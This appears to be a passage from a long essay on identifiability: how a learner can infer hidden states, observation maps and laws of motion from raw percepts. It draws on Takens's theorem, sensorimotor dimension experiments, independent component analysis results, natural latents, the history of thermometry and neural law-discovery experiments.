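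This doesn't contradict the theorem, because adding even a thousandth of X to the reading would let the reasoner tell the directions apart. A reasoner that reads X alone can also tell them apart, but it reconstructs a different symmetry. Reversing the signs of X and Y but not Z is a half turn about the Z axis. In a block of X readings, the same operation reverses the sign of every number, which is an inversion. *Assessing observability of chaotic systems using Delay Differential Analysis* (2020) notes that a single variable can't reproduce the original symmetry unless that symmetry was an inversion.

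The timing of the readings can also create ambiguity. If the wheel turned 180° a minute, the height would alternate between 0.5 and −0.5 whichever side the lamp was on, and more readings would not help. The theorem's conditions exclude this case by limiting how many states may repeat after only a few steps. Restricting the bridge rule to linear functions can cause failures too. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) describes a two-dimensional system in which no linear reading distinguishes all the states.

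Like Kalman's minimal models, Takens's reconstruction cannot recover a part of the world that never affects the reading. For example, a second wheel turning in a sealed room would not change the lamp's height, so no block of readings could reveal it.

In practice, experimenters seldom know whether Takens's guarantee holds for a given instrument. *Wasserstein Geometry of Information Loss in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) stresses that the guarantee is asymptotic and concerns only existence, and that when different states give the same readings, the lost information can't be recovered. It proposes a way to measure this loss from the data alone, a task it describes as an open problem when the system's equations are unknown.

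### An organism that does not know its own body

The reasoner has only watched so far, but it can learn more by moving. *Is there something out there?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) describes a simulated organism whose sensors and motors are connected to its brain in an arbitrary way, and gives a procedure the brain can use to work out the dimension of the group of rigid movements in the space around it.

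The procedure relies on an idea of Poincaré's. If a lamp moves a metre away from you and you walk a metre towards it, you see what you saw before, but if the lamp turns from red to green, walking will not undo the change. A reasoner can notice that its percepts have returned to what they were without knowing what they mean. The changes it can undo by moving are its first evidence of space.

The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation*, which describes a later implementation of the experiment, gives the formula

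d = p + e − b.

Here p is the number of independent ways the percepts can vary when only the body moves, e is the number when only the environment changes, and b is the number when both do. The difference d counts the variations that the body and the environment can each produce alone, and only these can cancel.

Suppose an eye slides along a rail and sees a lamp that slides along a parallel rail, and the percept depends only on the distance between them along the rails. Then p, e and b are all 1, so d is 1. Now suppose the eye is fixed in place but has an eyelid. The eyelid changes the image's brightness, and the lamp's movement changes the image's position. These two changes are independent, so b is 2 and d is 0. The organism can't compensate for anything the lamp does, and it has no evidence of a space in which it could move.

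In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied a more robust version of the method to the head of a virtual rat. It had two ears, eight whiskers and 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, which together gave 90 signals. A random matrix mixed these into the algorithm's 300 inputs, and another turned its 300 outputs into 16 controls. Six controls set the position and orientation of the head. Each eye had five more: three for its direction, one for the pupil and one for the eyelids. The environment consisted of nine lights that could move in three dimensions.

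The algorithm first issued small random commands while the lights stayed still. It then held its commands fixed while the lights moved, and finally combined the two sets of variations.

| What varied | Independent variations in the inputs |
|---|---|
| The body alone (p) | 14 |
| The lights alone (e) | 27 |
| Both (b) | 35 |
| Compensable variations (d = 14 + 27 − 35) | 6 |

The count for the body is 14 rather than 16, the number of controls, because closing the pupil and lowering the eyelids both reduce the light entering an eye. The lights account for 9 × 3 = 27. The rigid movements of ordinary space also have six dimensions, three for shifts and three for rotations. In n dimensions the number would be n(n + 1)/2, so a two-dimensional world would have given 3 and a four-dimensional one 10. The algorithm also found commands that moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands moved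 the head, eyes and eyelids in an uncoordinated way.

The random mixing didn't matter because the algorithm used only properties that stay the same when the code changes. Philipona and colleagues prove that two sensory systems differ only by an invertible recoding exactly when the same transformations of body and environment leave their percepts unchanged. In their example, the readings of a light sensor near a single point source depend on how the sensor works, but any sensor that responds only to brightness gives equal readings at equal distances from the source.

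Philipona and colleagues acknowledge that the technique in the 2003 experiment required unrealistic accuracy. It also treats the effects of movement as linear, which is accurate only for very small movements. *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018) proposes a way to relax this assumption. In the experiment, signals were already labeled as inputs or outputs, and the environment held still at times. A reasoner embedded in a physical world might have neither advantage.

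A compensable change can also be non-spatial. The virtual rat's lights never changed in brightness. If they could all dim together, opening both pupils would compensate for the dimming, and the count should rise from six to seven.

Even a correct count of six does not determine the geometry, because the rigid movements of Poincaré's hyperbolic space and those of a three-dimensional sphere also form six-dimensional groups. These groups differ in how their movements combine. In flat space, shifting left and then forwards takes you to the same place as shifting forwards and then left, while in curved space the order matters. Philipona and colleagues were only beginning to get results on how the movements combined when they wrote the paper. Poincaré's surveyor can learn how her own movements combine, but this would not decide between her two accounts, because rigid rods in curved space and shrinking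 rods in flat space give the same group.

### What kind of knowledge is this?

Russell would have called the decay rates, the loop and the six-dimensional group knowledge of structure, and Newman objected that such knowledge amounts to a count of hidden things. The tank readings show why it can amount to more. Suppose the two decay rates are 0.8 and 0.5. Every reading must then equal 1.3 times the previous one minus 0.4 times the one before that, whatever the starting state and the weights in C. After 2 and 1.4, the next reading has to be 1.02. It was 1.06, so this physics is false under every fixed linear bridge rule. The counter also fails, because under a linear rule its readings can only change by equal steps, and 2 and 1.4 would have to be followed by 0.8. Any physics can fit the readings if the reasoner can choose any table as its bridge rule, but not if the rule must be fixed and linear.

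The reasoner still has to limit the number of quantities. A linear physics with as many quantities as there are readings can fit any finite record, so the readings test a physics only when there are more of them than it could fit whatever their values. The readings also never rule out a larger world, such as one with a third, invisible tank, but any linear physics that fits them however long the record grows must have 0.9 and 0.5 among its rates.

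How much the reasoner can learn therefore depends on how freely it may redescribe the states and adjust the bridge rule to match:

| Redescriptions allowed | Some of what stays fixed |
|---|---|
| Linear changes of coordinates | Number of dimensions, decay rates, which states lie on a straight line |
| Smooth changes of coordinates | Number of dimensions, loops and holes, Lyapunov exponents |
| Continuous changes of coordinates | Number of dimensions, loops and holes |
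| Any relabelling of the states | Number of states, lengths of cycles |
| A new relabelling at every step | Number of states |

Decay rates, for example, can be recovered if we allow only smooth changes of coordinates, but not if we allow all continuous ones. If a quantity x keeps 90% of its value each minute, then x raised to the power 6.58 keeps only 50%, because 0.9^6.58 is about 0.5. This change of coordinates is continuous but not smooth in both directions, because the function that converts the new quantity back to x has infinite slope at zero. The last row of the table brings us back to Newman's count.

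The reasoner can learn about the world from these invariants, even though they are also facts about its percepts. The probabilities of the percepts determine anything that all observationally equivalent hypotheses share, including every invariant. For example, both decay rates can be calculated from a rule about the readings alone, that each equals 1.4 times the last minus 0.45 times the one before. But if the world is linear and the gauge is fixed, the reasoner can also conclude that at least two hidden quantities exist and decay at those rates. This conclusion depends on an assumption about the class of bridge rules as well as on the percepts, and if the assumption is false, the conclusion may be too.

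Even if the assumption is true, the reasoner doesn't know that there are two tanks. It could find out if it also knew, for example, that the hidden quantities don't influence each other, because only the two-tank world in the example meets that condition. Without an assumption like this, an agent that wanted to keep the slower tank full couldn't tell whether there was a slower tank.

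## Which further assumptions make the bridge rule and the physics unique?

Statisticians call the recovery of separate hidden quantities, such as the two tanks, independent component analysis. Their usual example is a party where several people talk at once and several microphones each record a different mixture of the voices. The voices are the latent states, the mixing is the bridge rule, and the task is to recover both from the recordings.

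Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this is possible if the mixing is linear and invertible and the voices are independent and not Gaussian (their values don't follow a bell curve). Suppose two independent voices each take every value between −1 and 1 with equal probability. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° makes a diamond, and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme the other has to be zero. A reasoner that looks for independent sources can therefore reject the rotated ones.

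### Two causes that can be rotated

This fails if both causes are Gaussian. Let z₁ be the height of a lamp and z₂ its brightness, each measured so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. If they are independent, their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) × exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. This means u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 are also independent and Gaussian. One hypothesis is that the world contains a height z₁ and a brightness z₂, which a camera turns into a picture. Another is that the world contains u and v, and the bridge rule rotates them back to z₁ and z₂ before applying the same camera mapping. Every picture has the same probability under both hypotheses, but under the second, changing u alone changes both the height and the brightness.

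If the bridge rule can be nonlinear, other distributions don't help either. For example, two independent quantities spread evenly between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.9 and 0.5. Converting each to the Gaussian value with the same share of the distribution below it gives 1.28 and 0. Rotating this pair by 45° gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. Doing this to every pair of values produces new quantities that are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones.

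Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had shown by 1999 that independent sources generally can't be recovered from nonlinear mixtures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version for machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density can be invertibly recoded in infinitely many ways that keep their distribution the same and make every new variable depend on every old one. The bridge rule can undo the recoding, so unlabelled data can't show which variables are the real ones.

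Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could recover the true causes in practice. They trained over 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose true causes they knew, using six methods with six settings each and 50 random seeds. The seed and the setting seemed to matter more than the method, and nobody could have picked out the good models without labels giving the true causes. They left open the possibility that the task could be done, since real data may have structure that a suitable assumption could exploit. Their theorem also treats the images as separate snapshots, whereas a reasoner's percepts come in order.

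### Sources that change over time

In 2016 Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka showed that changes in the sources' distributions over time can help. Suppose the lamp's height and brightness are always Gaussian, but their variances change over the day.

| Time of day | Variance of z₁ | Variance of z₂ | Covariance of u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Noon | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Evening | 1 | 9 | −4 |

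The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the two variances. In the morning it is zero, so the reasoner doesn't notice the rotation. At noon u and v are correlated, so they can't be the independent sources. If both variances always rose and fell by the same factor, the reasoner would learn nothing from the changes.

The method extends to nonlinear bridge rules because part of the bridge rule cancels. The density of a percept x is the density of the state z behind it, multiplied by a factor for how much the bridge rule stretches or squeezes the space of states there. The reasoner doesn't know this factor, but it is the same at noon as in the morning. Therefore

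log p(x | noon) − log p(x | morning) = log p(z | noon) − log p(z | morning).

In the example, the right-hand side is (3/8)z₁² minus a constant. The same comparison for the evening gives (4/9)z₂² minus a constant. Any rival hypothesis has to give the same differences for every percept, so the squares of its latent variables must be related to z₁² and z₂² in a simple way. If there are enough different times of day, each rival variable can depend on only one of the true ones.

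Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues generalized this in 2020 from time to any side variable the learner observes, if the sources are independent given its value. Most of this work aimed only to recover the latent states. In *Meta-iLaD*, Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026) prove a result that also covers the law of motion. They consider a system such as a pendulum whose length and damping are fixed during each recording but differ between recordings. The side variable is a few other recordings made under the same conditions. If d numbers describe the conditions, the learner needs at least 2d + 1 sufficiently different sets of recordings, which means at least five for length and damping. It then recovers these numbers up to their order, scale and zero point. Under a similar requirement, it recovers the state up to the order of its variables and a separate recoding of each one, and the law up to the same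 changes.

A method can recover the state without recovering the law. When Ye and colleagues tested an earlier method on a simulated pendulum, its estimates of the state correlated with the true values at 0.98, but its estimates of the conditions correlated at only 0.04. Its error in predicting later images was about 35 times that of the new method.

A reasoner inside the world would have to know that its bridge rule stayed the same while the sources changed. If the camera's lens warms up at noon, the stretching factor changes too and no longer cancels. The reasoner can partly test for this using its percepts. With a linear bridge rule, it can always find sources that are uncorrelated at two times of day, but it usually can't find sources that are also uncorrelated at a third time unless the world really contains them. If the test fails, the reasoner knows that something in its joint hypothesis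 is wrong, but it can't tell whether the error is in its assumptions about the lamp or about the lens.

### Known dynamics

A reasoner that already knew the physics would have less to work out. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, determined exactly what would remain unknown. Suppose the physics T takes each state to the next and the bridge rule B gives a different percept for every state. Each percept then determines the next one:

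o_(t+1) = B T B⁻¹(o_t).

A rival bridge rule B′ with the same physics fits all the percepts exactly when B′TB′⁻¹ = BTB⁻¹. Let a = B′⁻¹B, which translates each true state into the state that the rival assigns to the same percept. If we multiply the equation by B′⁻¹ on the left and by B on the right, we get

T a = a T.

Translating and then applying the law gives the same result as applying the law and then translating, which makes the translation a symmetry of the law. The reasoner therefore learns its bridge rule only up to the symmetries of the physics.

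For example, if the laws of motion work equally well in metres and inches, the reasoner can't learn which unit its latent states use. Now suppose it knows that a wheel turns 30° a minute. Adding 40° to every angle is a symmetry that just moves the zero mark. The translation that takes the angle θ to θ + 2° × sin(12θ) is also a symmetry, because the sine repeats every 30°, but a reasoner that used it would misjudge some angles by up to 2° and never find out. If the wheel sometimes turned 50° instead, and the reasoner knew when, this translation would no longer be a symmetry. Ahuja and colleagues prove that with several known laws, only the symmetries that all of them share remain. In a world where nothing changes, every invertible translation is a symmetry, so the reasoner can't learn anything about its bridge rule from the physics.

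If the reasoner doesn't know the law, it faces a second problem, which Ahuja and colleagues call imitation. One law can imitate another if some translation turns the first into the second. Suppose a quantity doubles every minute. Its logarithm to base 2 increases by 1 every minute, so a reasoner that considers both laws can't tell from its percepts whether the hidden quantity doubles or increases by equal steps. Considering more laws that the world never follows can only add imitators, and imitators are easy to construct in a class as flexible as large neural networks.

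*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) proves a similar result for differential equations. If the laws may be any functions and one state variable is unobserved, the data do not determine any of the laws, even if the reasoner observes every other variable directly.

Knowledge of the physics is therefore a strong assumption, because a reasoner that is still learning the physics lacks that knowledge. Engineers can calibrate a new camera on a pendulum because they learned about pendulums with other instruments, whose bridge rules they already trusted.

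### Gaussian noise

A reasoner might know something about the noise in its world without knowing the laws. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) assume that each state is an unknown smooth function of the previous one plus Gaussian noise whose spread doesn't depend on the state. The bridge rule can be nonlinear but must be smooth and invertible. They prove that the percepts then determine the state up to an affine map (a linear change of coordinates plus a shift).

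We can see why by letting the previous state play the part of the time of day. Suppose the noise has variance 1, and one previous state leads to an average of 0 while another leads to an average of 2. The difference between the two log densities at x is

−(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2.

The squares cancel, leaving a straight-line function of x. A rival hypothesis with the same kind of noise gives a straight-line function of its own variable. The two functions must be equal, so each variable is a straight-line function of the other. The same argument works in more dimensions if the averages vary in enough directions.

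*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a different argument to show that latent variables can be recovered from nonlinear percepts, up to a rotation or reflection. LeJEPA trains a network to assign a code to each percept. The codes of successive percepts should be as close together as possible, and the distribution of all the codes should be Gaussian, which stops the network from giving every percept the same code. Suppose the latent variables are independent and Gaussian, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value. The quadratic part of a code then has a correlation of only 0.9², or 0.81, from one percept to the next, and the cubic part has 0.9³, or about 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive codes less alike, so the best code is a linear function of the latent variables, and the Gaussian requirement leaves only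 rotations and reflections.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that within their class of worlds, only Gaussian latent variables give this guarantee, whereas Comon had to exclude Gaussian causes. The rotation that remains is the one that mixed the lamp's height with its brightness.

Klindt and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that the quantities that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. A reasoner can't confirm this from the distribution of its latent variables, since the right recoding can make any continuous quantity Gaussian, as we saw with the evenly spread ones. It can get some evidence from how states follow one another, because a recoding that makes the states Gaussian need not make the noise Gaussian and equal everywhere.

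### Interventions

A reasoner may be able to remove the remaining mixing by intervening in the world. In 2022 Johann Brehmer and colleagues identified latent causes using pairs of percepts from before and after an intervention, and in 2023 Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues did so without pairs. Tolle and colleagues apply interventions to systems that develop over time. They use "hard" interventions, which set a latent variable to a value that no longer depends on the past.

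Suppose a valve resets the slower tank to one litre, whatever it held before. If the other tank held b litres, it now holds 0.5b as usual. In the coupled world, p stands for the total and q for the total a minute later. After the reset, p is 1 + 0.5b and q is 0.9 + 0.25b. Both still depend on the past through b, so the reset has not cut either off from the past, but neither has followed its usual law. The reset is therefore not a hard intervention on p, on q or on both in the coupled world, although it is an intervention on one tank in the two-tank world.

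Tolle and colleagues prove that the percepts determine the state up to the order, scale and zero points of its variables if, for any two latent variables, some intervention affects exactly one of them. The learner doesn't have to be told which variables each intervention affects, as some earlier methods required. Ten interventions are enough to separate 1,024 variables if no two variables are affected by the same set of interventions. An agent with suitable valves could therefore learn that there is a slower tank, though not how many litres it holds.

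Tolle and colleagues applied their method to how an animal's brain weighs evidence before a choice. Its activity might be settling towards a single resting point, adding up the evidence along a line, or falling into one of two wells. These mechanisms can produce recordings that look the same. In simulations with interventions, a nonlinear model recovered all three. A linear model given the same data recovered the first two but merged the two wells into one, because interventions can't correct for a class of physics that leaves out the true mechanism.

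The reasoner also has to assume that its interventions act on the world and do not change its bridge rule. If it throws a towel over its camera, every pixel goes black, and the percepts stop depending on the past. Under the theorem's assumptions, it would have to attribute this change to the world.

### Does the reasoner know its own actions?

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the result about LeJEPA to a learner that acts. They assume that the state follows

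s_(t+1) = A s_t + C a_t + noise,

where a_t is the action, A and C are unknown matrices, and the states, actions and noise are Gaussian. The bridge rule is an unknown invertible function. Under two further conditions, a learner that predicts its own codes as well as possible recovers the states and both matrices up to a single rotation or reflection.

One condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. For example, a robot might always add water equal to 5% of a tank's level each minute, while the level falls by 5% a minute overall. The tank might keep 90% of its water each minute and the robot's action have its full effect, since 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Or the tank might keep 85% and each action have twice the effect, since 0.85 + 2 × 0.05 is also 0.95. The two hypotheses give different predictions for what would happen if the robot stopped adding water, but it never stops. If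 the robot varies its actions only slightly, its predictions can be accurate during training but still very wrong for other actions.

The other condition is that the least predictable latent variable must be easier to predict than nonlinear functions of the others. If we add noise to the two tanks and leave them alone, the predictable share of the variance is 0.9² = 0.81 for the slower tank and 0.5² = 0.25 for the faster one. A quadratic function of the slower tank's level has a predictable share of 0.81², or about 0.66. This is more than 0.25, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will recover the faster tank. If that tank kept 85% of its water, its share would be 0.72 and the condition would hold.

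Both Zhang's and Tolle's theorems assume that the learner knows what actions it took. A reasoner inside the world has a record of its commands, just as it has a record of its percepts. It knows that it sent the number 3 to a motor, but not what the motor did, so its commands need a bridge rule too. Under Zhang's theorem, where C is unknown, the reasoner can learn what its commands do, but it has to assume that they keep doing the same thing. If a motor wears out or a cable comes loose, C changes, and the reasoner may mistake this for a change in the tanks.

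Tolle and colleagues also require interventions to be independent of the state of the world. A reasoner normally chooses its actions based on its percepts, which depend on that state. It could choose at random instead, but its random numbers come from a chip in the same world, so it has to assume that the chip's output is independent of the state of the tanks. Experimenters make a similar assumption whenever they randomize, and it seems to be one of the safer assumptions here.

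Videos show behaviour without recording the commands behind it, so some researchers treat actions as latent variables. Lachapelle's *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) studies when a learner can recover the actions from such videos. According to *World Action Verifier* (2026), Lachapelle's result is that the learner can do so up to a fixed relabelling under certain conditions. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) uses the fact that different people act differently in the same situation, and assumes that who is acting affects the next observation only through the action. Recovering the actions is harder if other things in the video move in step with them. According to *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), a learner may then need exponentially more data than one that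 has the action labels.

### One percept, one state

The theorems about changing sources, known dynamics, Gaussian noise and interventions all assume that the bridge rule is invertible, so that a single percept determines the whole latent state. This is hardly plausible for a reasoner inside a world, because its camera doesn't show what is behind a wall and one picture doesn't show how fast things are moving.

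Using several percepts at once, as in Takens's theorem, can relax the assumption. *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time* (2026) defines a weaker condition called uniform observability. Two different starting states must lead to different sequences of percepts, whatever actions the reasoner takes. The latent state can then include speeds, and a tank behind the wall if its water eventually reaches a gauge. But as in Takens's theorem, it can't include anything that never affects a percept.

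### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies a weaker requirement than a unique model. Two reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of percepts, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his model is.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are pictures of a lamp from two cameras. The lamp is red or green, and each lens has its own pattern of dust. Alice's latent variable is the lamp's colour, and it meets two conditions:

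- Mediation: once we know the colour, one picture tells us nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: we can read the colour off either picture alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets both conditions, but they require Bob's to meet only the first, mediation. Suppose one value of Bob's latent variable did not determine the lamp's colour. Given that value, we could still infer the colour in one picture from the colour in the other, so the pictures would not be independent, which contradicts mediation. Bob's latent variable must therefore determine the colour, even if he thinks in terms of something else.

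They also prove the converse, that only natural latents give this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first picture as his latent variable, because once we know the first picture, the second adds no information about it. Alice's variable must then be a function of the first picture alone, and by the same argument it must be a function of the second alone.

If its conditions hold only approximately, the theorem still holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, so the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But if one of the cameras showed the wrong colour 10% of the time, its picture would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour.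 The theorem would then allow Bob's variable to leave up to 0.94 bits, which is almost no guarantee because the colour is only one bit to begin with.

A natural latent may not exist, and Alice and Bob must first agree on how to divide their percepts into X₁ and X₂. But Alice can check both conditions within her own model, which she can't do for most of the assumptions above.

The guarantee also doesn't determine where in Bob's model the colour will be. Suppose his physics is just a counter, and he is unsure which of many tables is his bridge rule. Fixing the table fixes both pictures, so the table satisfies mediation. The theorem therefore applies, and the table determines the colour. But Bob's world contains a counter and no lamp, and the colour is a feature of his bridge rule. The theorem also can't help with things that the percepts don't record, because a natural latent can be read off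 each set of percepts.

### Regnault's thermometers

Wentworth and Lorell's main example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks far enough apart are otherwise nearly independent. People had to learn to measure temperature before they had a settled theory of heat, so they learned a bridge rule and a physics together. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing temperature* (2004).

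NYU lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* explain that we can't see temperature, so we infer it from something we can see, such as the height of a column of mercury. To do this we need a law that relates the two, but to test the law we would already need to know the temperature. Different liquids also give different readings. If thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water agree at 0° and 100°, then when the mercury shows 50°, the alcohol shows 44° and the water 26°.

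In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at 0° and 100° should give water at 50°, so the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to 50° in the mixture. Mercury did best of the liquids he tried. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton rejected this, and nobody could test the assumption without a thermometer they already trusted.

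Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, avoided theories of heat as far as he could. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a requirement he called comparability. Mercury thermometers did not meet it because different kinds of glass expand differently.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
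| 150° | 150.40° | 149.80° |
| 250° | 253.00° | 250.05° |
| 350° | 360.50° | 354.00° |

Air thermometers passed the test. When Regnault filled two with air at different densities, their readings differed by only 0.29° near 340°. He could not extend this result to all gases, because a thermometer filled with a gas identified in the notes as sulfuric acid differed from an air thermometer by almost 3° near 320°.

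Comparability also assumes that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Chang holds that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but that we can't accept anything that violates it as real. It is still a weaker assumption than De Luc's law about water, and a test based on it can fail. Regnault couldn't have chosen a type of thermometer if several types had each been consistent but disagreed with one another, or if none had been consistent.

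The rule that Cai's colour code must treat all four directions alike is the same kind of requirement. It assumes that Cai's four sensors are all the same type. Cai can't swap its sensors to check this, whereas Regnault could put his thermometers in the same bath.

Regnault's test did not determine the temperature scale. If we replace every reading T with T²/100, the scale still runs from 0 to 100 between freezing and boiling, and thermometers that agreed exactly before still agree. The two air thermometers near 340° now differ by about 2 of the new degrees, and the two mercury thermometers near 350° by about 46, so air is still the much better choice. But the old 50° is now 25°, so if De Luc's law about mixtures held on the old scale, equal amounts of water at 0° and 100° now give water at 25°, and we need a more complicated law of heat to explain it. According to NYU, Regnault never established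 that air expands in proportion to temperature.

In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a way to choose the temperature scale. Using Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, he defined a degree so that a given amount of heat would do the same work in falling by one degree anywhere on the scale. He then used Regnault's measurements to calculate how this scale compared with the air thermometer. Thomson needed a theory of heat to interpret the thermometer's readings, although Regnault had found the instrument reliable using hardly any such theory.

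## What happens when a machine is trained to learn both from raw data?

The theorems describe what a learner could recover with unlimited data and a perfect search through the hypotheses. A real learner has a few thousand pictures and a neural network that training adjusts in small steps. Since 2018, several groups have trained networks to find hidden variables and a law of motion together, mostly in systems whose laws the researchers already knew.

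Most of these groups used an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder compresses each percept, such as a video frame, into a few numbers, and the decoder is trained to reproduce the percept from them. If we treat the numbers as the latent state, the decoder is the bridge rule and the encoder is its inverse. The researchers added a third component, which calculates the next latent state and so acts as the physics. Training adjusts all three at once to reduce the total error, called the loss.

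### Planets seen from Earth

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) trained a network called SciNet to take the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and predict them for later weeks. They simulated 3,665 weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. SciNet had two latent variables, and the only law it could learn was to add a constant to each every week.

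The direction of Mars as seen from Earth doesn't change by a constant angle each week, because Mars appears to reverse whenever Earth overtakes it. As seen from the Sun, on the simulation's circular orbits, Earth advances steadily by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°. SciNet's latent variables were linear combinations of these two Sun-centred angles. Nothing in the training favoured the separate angles, since their sum also grows steadily, by 10.6° a week, and so does their difference, by 3.2°.

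The researchers therefore supplied the form of the law, and the network found coordinates to match. Iten and colleagues stress that researchers choose what counts as a good representation, and that it is not a property of the physical system. Their choice suited circular orbits, but the real orbit of Mars is an ellipse, and its Sun-centred angle advances about 45% faster when Mars is nearest the Sun than when it is farthest away. With real data, a network that could only add constants would have to store something else, such as the fraction of the Martian year that has passed. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) used the same set-up with a method that also learns equations, and again obtained linear combinations of Sun-centred angles.

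### The law with the fewest terms

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, allowed many more laws. They listed candidate terms, such as x, x² and xy, and let the training build an equation for each latent variable's rate of change out of them. The loss was

error in the reproduced percepts + λ₁ × error in the predicted change of the percepts + λ₂ × error in the predicted change of the latent state + λ₃ × total size of the coefficients,

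where the λs are weights that the researchers chose. After every 500 passes through the data, the procedure also deleted any term with a coefficient below 0.1. This resembles a penalty on the description length of the physics with no penalty on the bridge rule, although the fixed size of the decoder limits how complicated the bridge rule can be.

One test system was the Lorenz system, a model of a heated fluid. Champion and colleagues mixed its three variables and their cubes into 128 readings, and set the network to use three latent variables. For each system, they trained ten networks on the same data with different random starting weights.

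| System | Percepts | Laws found in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 128 readings | Two with 7 terms, two with 10, one with 11, five with 15 or more |
| Spiral wave in a chemical reaction | 10,000 pixels | Three linear oscillations, six nonlinear ones, one law with an extra term |
| Swinging pendulum | 2,601 pixels | Five correct laws, one linear oscillation, four laws with an extra term |

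The better of the two 7-term laws looked nothing like Lorenz's equations until the researchers rescaled its variables and shifted one of them. It then had the same form, with constants of 10.0, 27.7, 0.9 and 2.7, where the true values are 10, 28, 1 and 2.67. An overall scale remained arbitrary.

The 10-term laws fitted slightly better than the 7-term ones, but the researchers highlighted a 7-term law because it was simpler. We know this was the right choice because they had put the Lorenz equations into the simulation themselves. A reasoner in an unfamiliar world couldn't check its choice this way.

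Counting terms doesn't help choose between the linear and nonlinear laws for the spiral wave, because each had two terms and their errors were similar. The simulation began from a single starting state, so the data contained essentially one repeating pattern. The period of a nonlinear oscillation usually depends on its size, unlike that of a linear one, so data from waves of other sizes might have decided between the laws, in which case the underdetermination was only temporary.

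The method also needs nearly noise-free data, because it relies on rates of change. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) applied a related method to 390 frames of real video of a moving rod. It identified the dynamics accurately, but only with the right preprocessing, prior and training settings. These are easier to find if you already know what the answer should look like.

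### Straightening a warped video

An encoder, a decoder and a law can change together without affecting any prediction, just as we could swap black and white cells. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *Symbolic Pregression*, point out that the change can be any invertible function of the latent state, however complicated. They found that training normally produces one of the complicated versions, because these vastly outnumber the simple ones. They call this the Alexander principle, after a child who followed instructions in the most complicated way they allowed.

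To avoid this, they penalized laws for being nonlinear. Their data were simulated videos of a rocket in front of a fixed background, with 3,000 to 5,000 frames for each type of motion. The rocket moved without forces, under gravity, in a magnetic field or as if on a spring. In a fifth case, the restoring force grew with the cube of the distance, and no linear law was accurate. For that case, they increased the penalty until the predictions began to get worse, and kept the simplest law that was still accurate.

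Training failed in two ways at first. The loss measured prediction errors as distances in the latent space, so the network lowered it by shrinking the whole space, without predicting any better. Udrescu and Tegmark fixed this by dividing each error by the distance the state had just moved. The latent space also got stuck in folds, like a crumpled towel. They solved this by giving the network five latent dimensions in which to unfold it, and afterwards kept the two along which the states varied most.

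The two remaining coordinates matched the rocket's true horizontal and vertical position up to an affine map. They still did when the researchers warped every frame of the magnetic-field video, because the encoder and decoder absorbed the warping. The warping therefore made the bridge rule more complicated but left the physics unchanged.

The machine could not learn a counter because its encoder works from one frame at a time, even though uniform motion is the simplest law and the loss did not penalize complexity in the decoder. A rocket that flies straight up and falls back passes each height twice. The two frames are identical, so the encoder must assign them the same latent state. A state that moves steadily in a straight line never returns to where it was, so no choice of coordinates can turn gravity into uniform motion. The counter's table could give the same percept to many different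 states, but an encoder that gives each percept a single state rules this out.

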